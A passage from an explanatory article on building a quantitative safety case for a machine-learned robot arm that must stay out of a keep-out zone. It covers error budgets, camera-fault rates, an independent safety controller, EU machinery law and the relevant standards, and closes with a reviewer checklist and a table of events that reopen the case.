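The operating conditions, or operational design domain, include the five sensor ranges and the assumption that each setting stays constant during an episode. They also restrict everything else the tests held within limits: lighting, part type, a top speed of half a metre per second, the position of the zone, the camera model and its firmware, and the exact version of the policy and control software.

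| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor range covers the sensors in use | Mount drawings, calibration records, field logs | A camera installed at 3.5°, or many arms clustered in one part of the range |
| The policy meets its limit within the range | A test of the frozen policy on fresh random settings | A change to the policy after the test, or test settings that the builders had already used in training |
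| The simulator's error is within its limit | Paired real and simulated episodes, or real-arm tests that replace the simulator | An effect that the test leaves out, such as extra blur at long exposures |
| The arm detects departures from the conditions and stops in time | Trials in which the builders create each listed departure on purpose | A fault that disables the check along with the policy |

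In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) count robustness as safety evidence only when developers explicitly tie it to reducing a hazard. They do not list training with randomised sensors as evidence.

The case should also list the hazards that the top claim leaves out. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that robotics has traditionally treated safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states. A keep-out zone is one such set. The paper's examples of other hazards include a robot leaving a blanket on a space heater. The bench arm could stay out of the zone and still drop a heavy part on someone's foot, or leave a sharp-edged part where someone will pick it up.

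### One error budget

He and colleagues give a theorem that works as a budget. To show that the real failure rate is below a threshold θ, it is enough to show that

simulated failure rate + statistical error + robot-model error + environment-model error < θ.

The statistical error comes from running a finite number of simulations. The other two errors are the changes in the failure rate when the real robot, and then its real surroundings, replace the simulated ones. The theorem adds the absolute values of the errors, so even a simulator that overestimates the failure rate uses up part of the budget.

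For the bench arm, θ is 1,000 entries per million episodes. Suppose the builders divide this into 300 for the simulated rate with its statistical error, 400 for the two model errors together, and 300 for departures from the operating conditions. Checking the model errors with paired episodes takes more hardware episodes than testing the real arm directly, so the builders replace all four terms with one hardware test and keep the simulator for screening.

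The safety case must also include a term for knocked cameras. Suppose a camera is knocked out of its range once per 100 operating hours, or once per 18,000 episodes, and assume that every episode with the displaced camera fails. If the arm checks a bench marker before each episode, a knock affects one episode, which adds 56 failures per million. With hourly checks, a knock affects 90 episodes on average and adds 5,000 failures per million, five times the total budget.

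Knocks that the marker check misses can cause even more failures, because they go uncorrected until somebody inspects the camera by other means. If the check misses 1% of knocks and the camera is inspected once per 40-hour week, the missed knocks add 2,000 failures per million. Inspecting once per eight-hour shift lowers this to 400. Reducing it to 100 with the same shift inspections requires a check that misses at most 1 knock in 400.

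| Term | Failures per million episodes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with all sensors in range | 700 | Measured: about 5,850 hardware episodes with random settings and no entry |
| Camera knocked since the last marker check | 56 | Measured: no knock in about 410 operating hours |
| Knocks that the marker check misses | 100 | Measured: about 1,640 deliberate camera shifts, all detected |
| Frozen pictures, long delays and other listed faults | 100 | Assumed |
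| Reserve | 44 | |
| Total | 1,000 | |

Three of these terms depend on measurements that could be wrong by chance. The builders divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the three, so each needs 98.3% confidence. The hardware test has grown from 2,995 episodes to about 5,850, partly because of this confidence requirement and partly because it now has to show a lower rate, 700 per million instead of 1,000. The longer test takes about 98 hours with resets.

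The first term also assumes that the installed arms' settings are spread evenly over the range. If some settings are twice as common in use as in the test, the term could double to 1,400. The builders can check the spread by recording the setting of every arm they install.

### From episodes to operating hours

An arm that runs 20-second episodes without a break completes 180 an hour. At 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, its gripper enters the zone 0.18 times an hour, or once every 5.6 hours. That is 360 entries in a working year of 2,000 hours.

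An entry injures someone only if a hand is in the way. If a hand is in the zone 1% of the time, regardless of what the arm is doing, the gripper meets a hand about 3.6 times a year. The builders' target is far too lax for an arm working beside people, although it sounded strict as a rate per episode. Even the limit of 10⁻⁴ per item that He and colleagues cite for manipulation robots would allow an entry every 56 hours.

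The hourly rate depends on how busy the arm is. If the arm waits for people to refill the tray and completes only 60 episodes an hour, the hourly rate falls to 0.06, although the policy is no safer. The safety case should therefore state the per-episode and hourly rates and the assumed workload.

Industrial safety functions have much lower limits. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades those parts by how often they fail dangerously. Its level d, which is common on industrial robots, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The builders would need three million hours of testing without an entry, or about 340 years on one arm, to show that the policy enters the zone less than once per million hours.

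A second layer of protection can reduce entries into the forbidden zone to the required rate. Suppose a separate controller with its own encoders cuts the motor power before the gripper reaches the zone. This controller fails dangerously once per million hours, and an operator tests it at the start of every eight-hour shift. A failure then goes unnoticed for four hours on average, so the controller is unavailable for four millionths of the time. The policy still sends the gripper towards the zone 0.18 times an hour, but the gripper enters it only about 0.7 times per million hours.

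This multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If 1% of the policy's attempted entries come from a fault that also disables the controller, the gripper enters about once every 560 hours, roughly 2,500 times as often as the multiplication predicts. The builders therefore have more to gain from looking for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or encoder, than from running more policy tests.

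### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, and Directive 2006/42/EC applies until then. The Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury, and requires manufacturers to estimate both. A statistical bound can support that estimate and belongs in the technical documentation, which must include test results. Where sensor data control safety-related operations, the documentation must also describe the system's limitations and how the manufacturer tested it.

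The Regulation's requirements for control systems and protective devices set no permitted failure rate, so a manufacturer cannot comply just by keeping failures below some rate. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or minimise the risks through design, then protect people from the risks that remain, and finally warn users about any residual risk. Where a risk of dangerous contact with moving parts persists, the machine needs guards or protective devices. A protective device must keep people from reaching moving parts, and the failure of one of its components must stop the machine or prevent it from starting. A learned policy that enters the zone 0.18 times an hour leaves a risk of dangerous contact, so the bench arm needs a conventional safeguard as well as its statistical bound.

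The choice of safeguard also affects who has to assess the arm. The Regulation has a separate category for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. These products always need assessment by an independent body, according to the UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The Regulation does not list "self-evolving" among its definitions, so it is unclear whether the category includes a network that stops learning before installation. The builders can avoid the question by giving the safety function to the separate controller and using the policy only to move parts.

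In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add requirements equivalent to the AI Act's high-risk ones to the Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, instead of the AI Act's applying to machinery directly. According to the UK memorandum, these include risk management, data governance, human oversight and incident reporting. The memorandum also states that AI used solely for automation or performance does not perform a safety function, and that few machines are likely to meet the high-risk threshold at present.

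Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may show conformity by following the AI Act's standards. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised machinery standards for AI are available yet and that much will depend on what the Commission writes.

### What the technical standards add

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, applies most directly to the bench arm. Its 2025 revision relies on conventional safety functions, such as protective stops and monitored limits on speed and position. The separate controller provides a function of this kind.

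Four other frameworks deal more directly with autonomy or machine learning, though two of them cover only road vehicles:

- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets developers choose and justify their evidence.
- AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, provides argument templates for a machine-learned component, from its safety requirements through its training data to its verification and deployment.
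- ISO 21448 covers danger from road vehicles in which nothing has broken, for example when glare defeats a working camera.
- ISO/PAS 8800 extends road-vehicle safety engineering to AI components.

All four allow a statistical bound as one piece of evidence, but none specifies a failure rate below which a learned policy counts as safe.

### The dispute over probabilistic arguments

He and colleagues, as noted at the start, prefer a proven limit on the failure rate to both simulated test scores and a proof of perfect safety. Such a limit also gives the public a definite number to accept or reject. They cite a survey in which half of the respondents would accept a self-driving car with a crash rate below 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population". (The other half would presumably want a lower rate.)

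The most obvious objection is that the required failure rates are too low to test. He and colleagues concede that aircraft and self-driving cars would need an impractically large number of ordinary random tests. They propose proving that the system is safe in as many scenarios as possible, then testing only the rest with methods that seek out rare failures. With the bench arm's second layer, the builders instead test a policy that fails fairly often and a controller that engineers already know how to assess. Both approaches replace an impractical test with an assumption, the first about how often the untested scenarios occur and the second about whether the policy and controller fail independently.

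Critics can also say that the assumptions are untestable. He and colleagues say the theorem's two model errors are hard to measure, and suggest either costly real-world trials or statistical estimates of how the two distributions differ. DNV replies that conditional evidence is still valuable when the assumptions are explicit, so that others can examine, challenge and update them.

DNV's reply works well for assumptions that somebody can check while the arm is in use, such as a camera yaw below 3 degrees. It is weaker for the assumption that the builders have listed every important fault, because nobody can check for a fault that nobody has thought of. The separate controller covers camera faults that the builders didn't list.

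Finally, a budget can look more precise than it is. The bench arm's budget adds up to exactly 1,000 failures per million, but 100 of these are a guess. If knocks happen every 20 hours instead of every 100, the total rises to about 1,580 even without the reserve. The budget is still useful because it shows that the knock rate deserves more attention than the last digit of the policy's failure rate. An argument without numbers would rest on the same guesses and make them harder to see. The builders should label every number as measured, calculated or assumed, and show how the total changes if the assumed ones are wrong.

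### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find most of the weak points in such a case with ten questions:

1. Does the top claim name the harm, the software version, the operating conditions and the workload?
2. Does it cover every installed arm, most of them or only the average?
3. What is the source of each sensor range, and has anyone measured the arms already installed?
4. Did the builders use any of the test settings to train, adjust or choose the policy?
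5. How many tests did they run in total, including the ones that failed?
6. Which numbers in the budget did they measure, and which did they assume?
7. Does the total still meet the target if the assumed numbers double?
8. Which single fault could disable both the policy and the separate safeguard?
9. Did they create each listed fault on the real arm and measure how far the gripper travelled before it stopped?
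10. Who has to stop the arm when a condition no longer holds, and how will that person find out?

The answer to the seventh question is no for the bench arm. Doubling the assumed 100 failures per million adds another 100, which exceeds the reserve of 44 and brings the total to 1,056. The builders would have to test for those faults, or lower another term, before the case could pass.

### Events that reopen the case

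A traditional safety case changes little between redesigns. Lee and colleagues warn that AI systems often depend on models that an outside supplier can update without notice, so the approved configuration may not stay fixed. If the bench arm's policy ran on a supplier's server, an overnight update could invalidate every test. The builders should store the approved version on the arm and have the software check at each start that it is the version in use.

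| Event | What no longer holds | Work needed before the arm restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New camera of the same model | The recorded sensor setting | Recalibrate and confirm that the setting is in range |
| Different camera model or new firmware | The test results, because the pictures may differ | Compare the policy's commands on old and new pictures, then repeat the hardware test |
| Retraining or new control software | The limit on the policy's failure rate | Repeat the hardware test on fresh settings |
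| Expired calibration | The evidence that the sensors are in range | Recalibrate, and review past episodes if a sensor was out of range |
| Logged out-of-range event | The knock rate in the budget | Inspect the arm and recalculate the budget |
| Moved zone, higher speed or new type of part | The operating conditions | Repeat the risk assessment and the tests it affects |

A single logged event can put the total over budget. The knock rate of once per 100 hours was based on 410 hours without a knock. One knock in those hours would have put the upper limit at about one per 68 hours and the total at 1,030 failures per million, even without the reserve. Inspecting the cameras twice per shift instead of once would reduce the total to about 960.

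The separate controller's log provides a more direct check, because each stop it logs at the zone's edge is a time the policy would otherwise have entered the zone. One arm completes 7,200 episodes in a 40-hour week, more than in the whole hardware test. If its failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it will average 7.2 stops a week and reach 13 or more in about one week in 30. A week with 13 stops is therefore a good reason to take that arm out of service and investigate.

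The legal triggers are narrower than these. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A planned retraining falls outside this definition, even though it invalidates the policy's test results. A type-examination certificate from an independent body lasts at most five years, and the builders may retrain the policy many times in that period.
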